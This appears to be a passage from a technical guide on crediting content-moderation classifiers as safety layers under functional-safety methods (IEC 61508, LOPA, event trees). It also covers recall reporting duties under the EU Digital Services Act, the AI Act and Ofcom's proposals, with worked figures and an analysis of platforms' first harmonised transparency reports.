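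*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) reports that the standard does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above because AI may make software harder to verify, understand, predict and keep free of design faults. The row it cites is about AI for fault correction, so applying it to all AI is an interpretation. The reasons still fit a content classifier well, because nobody can confirm by inspecting its weights that it will catch a particular threat.

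This advice does not rule out SIL 1, and a PFD of 0.1 is at the edge of that level. But IEC 61508 has a separate scale for functions in frequent or constant use, based on dangerous failures per hour. On that scale, the limit for SIL 1 is 0.00001 per hour, or about one failure in 11 years. If only breaches of the floor count as failures, the example classifier has 0.4 failures a year. That is about 0.00005 per hour, nearly five times the limit.

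The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association expects the third in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). According to IEC, the new software part reached the final-text stage on 1 June 2026.

The draft sorts AI into technology classes. Broadly, existing safety standards are sufficient for class I, class II needs additional methods, and no known set of methods is sufficient for class III. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1* covers class I, but covers class II only when combined with the extra requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it applies safety integrity levels only to the hardware. The scope of BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 3* also mentions class III software, so the two drafts don't quite match. A classifier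 based on a large language model would probably fall into class II or III.

TS 22440 is unfinished. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period for the committee draft of part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists the requirements part, *Artificial intelligence*, and the companion guidance part as projects. The only one of these AI documents already published is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It is a technical report, so it describes risks and methods but sets no requirements that a classifier could meet.

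### The case for limited credit

LOPA already allows credit for a human operator, who is hard to inspect, varies from day to day and sometimes makes inexplicable mistakes. The plant has to define the operator's task narrowly, measure the success rate in drills and keep records, but it doesn't have to understand the operator's reasoning. If 90% success in drills is enough for an operator, it seems inconsistent to refuse credit for a classifier that catches 97% of a narrow class of items in regular, independent tests.

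The rules for operators also offer a way to limit that credit. Bridges and colleagues allow a plant to credit the same work group only once per scenario, because people who work together share information and mistakes. By the same rule, all the language models together would get one credit per scenario, at least until someone measures how often they miss the same cases.

The case for independence is stronger when there is a separate layer that doesn't learn from data. TR 5469 covers this arrangement, which ISO/IEC describe as using non-AI safety functions to protect AI-controlled equipment. For a content service, such a layer might be a list of digital fingerprints of known harmful files. Yang's results suggest that adding simple rules to a model helps more than adding a second model, provided the rules cover the subject.

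The comparison with operators fails for attackers, who can study the classifier and adapt to it, whereas a gas leak doesn't adapt to the operator. The comparison is also weaker for new kinds of harm, because an operator may notice that something looks wrong without having a rule for it. Neither objection applies to ordinary users posting familiar material, on which a service can test the classifier extensively. The classifier can therefore reasonably receive limited credit in those scenarios, but it should receive none elsewhere.

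### A decision procedure

The owner can work through these steps for each scenario, with the independent verifier checking the result:

1. Name the scenario: the harm, the language, the medium, who posts the item and what outcome the service wants to prevent.
2. Estimate how often the event occurs and set a tolerable frequency.
3. Give no credit if the standard doesn't cover the scenario, the classifier is in breach for it, or the vendor can change the model without the service noticing.
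4. Give no credit if people can keep rewording a blocked item without any limit on the number of tries. If there is a limit, use the chance of success over all permitted tries.
5. Calculate the average miss rate of the whole barrier, including periods below standard, unscored items and reviewers' mistakes. Use the upper confidence bound for the test result.
6. If another layer comes first, test the classifier on the items that layer misses, and use the miss rate for those.
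7. Give full credit, a factor of ten, if the result is at most 0.10. Give partial credit if it is between 0.10 and 0.50, rounding the reduction down. Above 0.50, give none.
8. Withdraw the credit after a failed re-test, an overdue re-test or an untested change.

LOPA doesn't allow partial credit, so a service that wants to give a classifier partial credit has to use an event tree. The tree maps each path an item can take and assigns each branch its measured probability. For example, if the main classifier misses 1,000 of 10,000 harmful items and the backup misses 400 of those 1,000, then 400 get past both. This calculation doesn't assume that the two classifiers fail independently.

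Suppose the example service wants credit for catching graphic violence in images. The classifier misses 15 of 500 test images, or 3%, with an upper bound of 4.6%. It is below standard 11% of the time, with a miss rate of 30% during those periods. Using the upper bound for the rest of the time, the average miss rate is 7.4%. If reviewers wrongly release 5% of the violent images it flags, the barrier's overall miss rate is 12%, and the classifier gets only partial credit. If requiring two reviewers to agree before release cuts wrong releases to 1%, the overall miss rate falls to 8.3%, and the classifier gets full credit.

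For the service's main scenarios, the procedure gives:

| Scenario | Miss rate | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence in images from ordinary users, two reviewers per release | 0.083 | Full, for this scenario only |
| All harmful items from ordinary users in listed languages | 0.166 | Partial: sixfold |
| Threats in romanised Bangla | 0.44 or more | None: in breach |
| Someone who keeps rewording a blocked post | 0.65 after ten tries, or more | None |
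| Anything in an unlisted language | Unknown | None |

Step 6 can change the answer even for the first row. Suppose ordinary users post copies of known attack videos 2,000 times a year, and the service can tolerate 20 of them reaching viewers. Its fingerprint list misses 10% of the copies. If the classifier and its reviewers miss 10% of those, 2,000 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 20 copies reach viewers each year, which just meets the target. But the copies that get past the list are mostly cropped, mirrored or filtered, and the same edits may cause the classifier to miss them too. If tests on edited copies show that the classifier and its reviewers miss 30%, then 60 copies a year reach viewers, and the service needs another layer.

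## Meeting monitoring and accuracy-reporting duties in EU law

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, will probably require a service that operates in the EU to publish its classifier's recall, even if the service leaves the classifier out of its internal risk calculation. The AI Act has stricter rules on accuracy and monitoring, but they apply to few content classifiers. Neither law sets a minimum recall or explains how to measure it, and the first reports under the DSA's common template contain figures from 0.0015 to 0.9996.

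### Who has to report under the DSA

Article 15 of the DSA requires intermediary services, which are companies that transmit, store or publish what their users send, to report on their content moderation at least once a year. Under Article 15(1)(e), the report must describe any automated moderation, including its purposes, its safeguards and "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Companies with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in yearly turnover or assets are exempt, unless they run a very large platform. A chatbot that generates its own answers fits the definition of an intermediary service less clearly than a site that stores users' posts.

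A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can become a "very large online platform", which brings extra duties. It has to report every six months, assess its risks every year and pay for a yearly independent audit. Article 42(2)(c) also requires it to report separate accuracy figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages.

Suppose the example service has 50 million monthly users in the EU, so that all these duties apply. It supports 24 languages, but not the same 24 as the EU's official languages. Bangla, Tamil, Arabic and Turkish are not official EU languages, though millions of people in Europe speak Arabic and Turkish. The law therefore doesn't require a recall figure for any of these four, while the example standard requires one for every language on its list.

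### What the template asks for

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) turns the phrase about accuracy indicators into a spreadsheet, which platforms have had to use since 1 July 2025. It has rows for accuracy, precision and recall. The main requirements for automated moderation are:

- separate rows for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier
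- separate figures for content the platform found itself and content that others reported
- a description of the method and of the input data, in up to 5,000 characters
- a measure of exposure, such as the share of all views that went to illegal or banned content

The exposure measure is essentially prevalence weighted by views. Platforms can also use the template to report other suggested indicators, including the miss rate, and to describe how accurate their human reviewers are.

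When an item contains several languages, the platform counts it under the language that contains the violation. If a German video has English subtitles and only the subtitles break the rules, the platform counts the video as English. If only the images break the rules, the platform doesn't count the video under any language. The figures by language may therefore cover only a small part of the harm on a service where people mostly post pictures.

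Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that counts of removals and appeals can't show whether moderation is accurate, and thinks precision and recall are unlikely to appear in the basic reports. The template requires both, but it defines recall so loosely that Davy's objection still partly holds.

The instructions ask for recall "for automatically removed content". Taken literally, this is impossible to calculate, because recall also depends on the harmful items that nobody removed. Each platform has to decide which misses to count. On the same day, with the same classifier, the example service could report any of these:

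| What the service counts | Calculation | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items flagged, out of all harmful items | 9,000/10,000 | 0.90 |
| Harmful items flagged, out of those that the classifier or users found | 9,000/9,100 | 0.99 |
| Harmful items still blocked after review, out of all harmful items | 8,550/10,000 | 0.86 |
| Harmful items removed without any review, out of all harmful items | 500/10,000 | 0.05 |

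The last row assumes that the classifier automatically removes the highest-scoring items, and that these include 500 harmful ones a day. Only the second figure, which is the proactive rate under another name, is really misleading. The other three are correct but measure different things.

### The first harmonised reports

The first reports on the new template cover July to December 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the reports of eight large social media platforms. The last column of this table estimates what share of the tested items broke the rules. This estimate is calculated from the other figures and does not come from the study.

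| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown | Violating share of tested items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 24 languages | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 24 languages | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 22 languages | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | None | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | By country | Impossible |
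| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | By country | About 96% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 7 languages | About 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | By country | About 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | By country | About 59% |

Four platforms reported by language, and only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. The study is inconsistent about LinkedIn, which it counts among the four but later describes as reporting by country. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of its content, or can't because of the content type, so it used country as a proxy for language. Country is a poor proxy in places like Belgium, which has three official languages.

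### How accuracy can be 1.00 when recall is 0.52

Facebook's accuracy and recall figures are compatible because most content is harmless. Suppose a platform tests a million items, of which 1,000 are harmful. With a recall of 0.52, its classifier catches 520 and misses 480. At a precision of 0.96, it also wrongly flags about 22 harmless items. That makes about 502 errors, so accuracy is 0.9995, which rounds to 1.00. If recall fell to 0.10, accuracy would be 0.9991, which also rounds to 1.00.

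The same reasoning works in reverse. Let A be accuracy, P precision, R recall and h the share of tested items that are harmful. Misses make up h(1 − R) of the items. For every P correct flags there are 1 − P false ones, so false flags make up hR(1 − P)/P. The two kinds of error add up to 1 − A, which gives

h = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 1.00, so it is at least 0.995, and h is at most 0.005/0.502, or about 1%. For TikTok, h is 0.082/0.085, or about 96%. The formula assumes that a platform calculated all three figures on the same items. If it averaged them over several classifiers, the estimate could be quite inaccurate. Snapchat's figures give an h of about 145%, so they can't all describe the same items. Trujillo and colleagues recommend automatic checks before publication, and this formula would be a useful one.

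Judging by the estimates, the platforms seem to have tested very different kinds of samples. Facebook's and Instagram's figures are consistent with a sample of ordinary traffic. If TikTok and X had also sampled ordinary traffic, their figures would mean that most posts on each platform break its rules, which is implausible. They probably tested preselected posts, such as those that users had reported or a classifier had flagged.

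A test set with many harmful items can still give a valid estimate of recall if those items are typical of the harm on the service and don't come mainly from the classifier's own flags. The figures for X and TikTok don't show where their harmful items came from.

The effect on precision and accuracy is clearer. If 96% of TikTok's tested items broke the rules, flagging every item would have given an accuracy of 0.96, better than the reported 0.918. The reported figures also imply that the system wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless items in the set. That error rate on ordinary traffic would remove most of the platform's content, so the set must have contained mainly borderline cases.

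YouTube has the opposite result for user content. With a recall of 0.0015, its system caught about 16 of the 10,800 violating items in every million. A system that never flagged anything would have had the same accuracy, 0.989. Trujillo and colleagues don't explain the recall figure, but it can hardly describe all of YouTube's automated moderation. YouTube reported taking 29.95 million actions on user content on its own initiative. If automation had taken all of them and caught only 0.15% of violations, there would have been about 20 billion violating items in six months, or more than 40 for every monthly user in the EU. Either the recall covers only a small class of fully automatic removals, as in the last row of the example service's table, or it is a mistake.

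Ranking the platforms by recall would therefore be unfair. Facebook's 0.52, which looks like one of the worst results, may come from one of the better measurements. A regulator who treated it as a failure would encourage other platforms to test on easier items. Precision figures also need careful comparison. Facebook reported 0.96 for its automated moderation, and half a year later Meta put the precision of Facebook's enforcement worldwide at around 91%. These figures don't contradict each other, because they differ in scope and period.

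The example service, with its precision of 0.15, would look bad in such a ranking too, because it deliberately sends doubtful items to reviewers.

### Mismatched records

Platforms also have to send the Commission a record of each moderation decision, with the reason for it and whether they used automation. These records go into a public database, which received 630 million of them from the eight platforms in the second half of 2025. Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the reports, which ought to describe the same decisions:

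| Platform | Own-initiative actions in the database | In the report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |

The counts are for actions under the platforms' own terms and conditions. The records are also inconsistent about automation. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as made without automation, which the researchers consider implausible because most were made on the day the user posted the item.

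The researchers suspect that separate teams prepare the two sets of data. The example service can avoid this by generating both from the log that its reviewers and engineers already use. The team would first need to agree on a few definitions, such as whether withholding an item until a reviewer decides counts as an automated measure.

Sharing systems between services causes a similar problem. Meta (2025) noted in an earlier transparency report for Facebook that it could not always provide data for Facebook alone. The template requires one report per service. If two services use the same classifier, each needs its own sample, because recall depends on what people post on each service.

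### The second round and the platforms' method notes

The next reports, for January to June 2026, came out in August. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* links to new ones from LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, X and Google, which owns YouTube. Readers can now compare two half-years on the same template for the first time. The Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents such comparisons as a way to identify trends.

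For recall, this is less simple than for counts of removals. If a platform's recall rises from 0.52 to 0.70, the classifier may have improved, or the platform may have changed its sample, its labellers or its definition of a miss. The template requires platforms to disclose changes that alter how they calculate their figures, so a reader should start with the method notes and compare four things:

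- which harmful items the platform counts as misses
- how it selected the test items, and from which months
- who labelled them, and under which version of the policy
- whether the figure covers the classifier alone or the decision after human review

The recall figure is almost impossible to interpret if the note leaves out the first two. For example, if YouTube's recall for user content changed from 0.0015 to 0.90, a new definition would be a far more likely explanation than a better model.

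### What the audits check

Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms to have an outside auditor check their compliance at least once a year. The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, together with a response to the recommendations. Zornetta (2026) considers the audits one of the DSA's most significant innovations, because critics have long described platforms' transparency reports as public relations that nobody could verify.

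An auditor can check whether a platform published its recall, followed the method it described and kept the underlying data. But the law sets no minimum recall, so a platform that correctly reports a recall of 0.05 meets its reporting duty. The auditor would have better grounds for objecting under Article 35, which requires very large platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they have identified. A classifier that catches one threat in twenty is hard to defend as an effective measure unless other measures catch most of the rest.

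In Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), which covers June 2024 to May 2025, the auditors' recommendations concern terms and conditions, the handling of users' reports, trusted flaggers (expert organisations whose reports get priority), recommender systems and risk assessment. None concerns Article 15, but this doesn't mean the auditors approved YouTube's recall figures. The audit period ended before the template took effect, and the first harmonised report belongs to the following audit year.

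For the example service, the independent verifier's work should make the audit easier. The auditor can start from the sealed test items, the relabelled samples and the change records instead of the published number. The verifier shouldn't also be the auditor, because they would be checking their own work.

### Whether the AI Act applies

The AI Act's main rules on accuracy and monitoring apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, exams, border control and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk as a safety component of a product, such as a machine or a toy, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law.

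Content moderation is not on the list, so an ordinary platform's classifier is not high-risk. The list does include safety components of "critical digital infrastructure", but that term refers to facilities such as data centres and internet exchange points, not to ordinary platforms.

The same model can become high-risk in another setting. Using it to scan staff messages and evaluate employees' behaviour probably falls under the employment entry in Annex III. A filter that stops a talking toy from giving a child dangerous advice could be high-risk as a safety component if the toy needs a third-party assessment.

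An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

For a classifier that does qualify, the Act comes closer to a performance standard than the DSA. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must state the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use, and protect the system against attempts to manipulate it, including inputs designed to cause mistakes. The Act doesn't define "appropriate", so the provider still has to choose the minimum levels.

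Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. This duty covers both drift monitoring and re-tests, but sets no interval between tests. A provider who tracked only the flag rate could still claim to be monitoring.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that re-tests within three days of an incident, as the example standard requires, would have a first result before most of these deadlines.

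The Act's rule on changes resembles the FDA's. It requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is either a change to the system's intended purpose or a change that affects compliance and that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment. Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count if the provider described them in advance. If the example classifier were high-risk, monthly retraining within the limits of its change plan would probably be exempt, but a new base model would probably need a new assessment.

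A fall in recall caused by new slang does not count as a modification, because nobody has changed the system. The provider can discover it only through monitoring under Article 72, so a weak monitoring plan is a more serious problem for a classifier than for most equipment.

### General-purpose models and their safeguards

Since August 2025, separate rules have required companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation up to date and give the necessary parts to businesses that build on their models. These rules offer some help with vendor updates to a service whose classifier uses such a model, but they do not guarantee a notice period.

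Developers of the most capable models have further duties under Article 55 because these models may pose systemic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The developers have to test the models, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties concern the risk from the model as a whole, and the Act doesn't require a classifier.

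The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety chapter lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs as an example of a safeguard. Under the chapter, safeguards should hold up under adversarial pressure and include a safety margin that allows for people getting around them. This corresponds to the survivability requirement in the example standard, though again without a number. If a developer's safety case depends on a classifier that catches 95% of dangerous requests, a fall to 80% would undermine that case even if the model itself hadn't changed. The developer therefore needs a recall floor and re-tests as much as a platform does, particularly for determined attackers.

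### Ofcom's criteria in Britain

In June 2025, Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, proposed that certain larger or riskier services use automated tools to detect some kinds of illegal content and content harmful to children, where suitable tools exist. Under the proposed criteria, a provider would test a tool on suitable data, configure it to balance precision against recall, keep checking its performance and have people review an appropriate share of what it detects.

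The proposal also set no numerical minimum. It improves on the DSA template by connecting the test to a decision, since a provider would have to judge whether a tool meets the criteria before relying on it. A service with British users should check the version of Ofcom's code in force, because the final criteria can differ from those proposed.

The Act does provide for minimum accuracy standards in one situation. Ofcom can order a service to use accredited technology against terrorist content or child sexual abuse material, and accreditation depends on standards that a government minister approves.

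### Matching the duties to the performance standard

A service with a working performance standard already has most of what these laws require:

| Duty | What the law leaves open | Where the example standard covers it |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 15(1)(e): report accuracy and error rates | Minimum recall, sampling method, which misses count | Recall floor, random samples, confidence bound |
| DSA, Article 42(2)(c): report by official language | Number of test items, other languages | Annex with a floor for each language |
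| DSA template: report exposure | How to sample views | View-weighted prevalence |
| DSA, Article 35: take effective measures | What counts as effective | Limit of 1,500 misses a day |
| DSA, Article 37: have a yearly audit | How the auditor should test recall | Independent checks and sealed items |
| AI Act, Article 15, high-risk only: appropriate accuracy for life | Level and metric | Recall floor and list of evasion tricks |
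| AI Act, Article 72, high-risk only: monitor performance | Test interval | Drift alarms and quarterly re-tests |
| AI Act, Article 73, high-risk only: report serious incidents | How to look for similar misses | Re-test within three days |
| AI Act, high-risk only: reassess substantial modifications | Tests for each kind of change | Change plan and full reviews |

The service shouldn't lower its recall floor just because the law accepts less, and it shouldn't base the floor on other platforms' published figures, which may measure something else.

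The two quarterly re-tests in each half-year can supply the overall recall figure. Each includes 140,000 random labels of items the classifier passed, so a six-month report can use 280,000. If reviewers find 28 misses among them, estimated recall is 0.90, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 0.93. The value column has room for only one number, so the interval goes in the column for contextual information. The note there might read:

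> Recall is the share of all harmful items that the classifier flagged for review. Reviewers labelled 280,000 randomly chosen items that the classifier had passed between 1 January and 30 June, and found 28 harmful ones. The 95% interval for recall is 0.86 to 0.93 and does not account for labelling errors. Allowing for reviewers' mistakes, the service blocked about 86% of harmful items. Precision is low because the classifier sends doubtful items to reviewers, who decide whether to remove them.

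The figures for individual languages need a different method, because 28 misses across 24 languages average only about one each. The service can instead use its test sets of 250 harmful items per language. The average of the resulting figures won't necessarily equal the overall recall, and the method description should explain why.

Under the template's instructions, a service enters 0 when the result is zero and leaves a row blank when the requirement doesn't apply. For a language the service has never tested, entering 0 would mean that the classifier catches nothing in that language, and copying the overall figure would be worse. The most accurate choice is to leave the row blank and give the reason, since the Commission treats a report as incomplete if it omits parts without a specific and objective reason.

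Platforms have two months after each reporting period to publish their reports. That is enough time to relabel doubtful items, but teams will find some errors later, for instance that reviewers misread part of the policy. The regulation allows corrected reports as long as the platform marks each version clearly and keeps all of them public for at least five years. Snap, for example, published the first version of its *European Union DSA Transparency Report* (2026) on 27 February 2026 and version 2.0 on 1 April, and both remain available.
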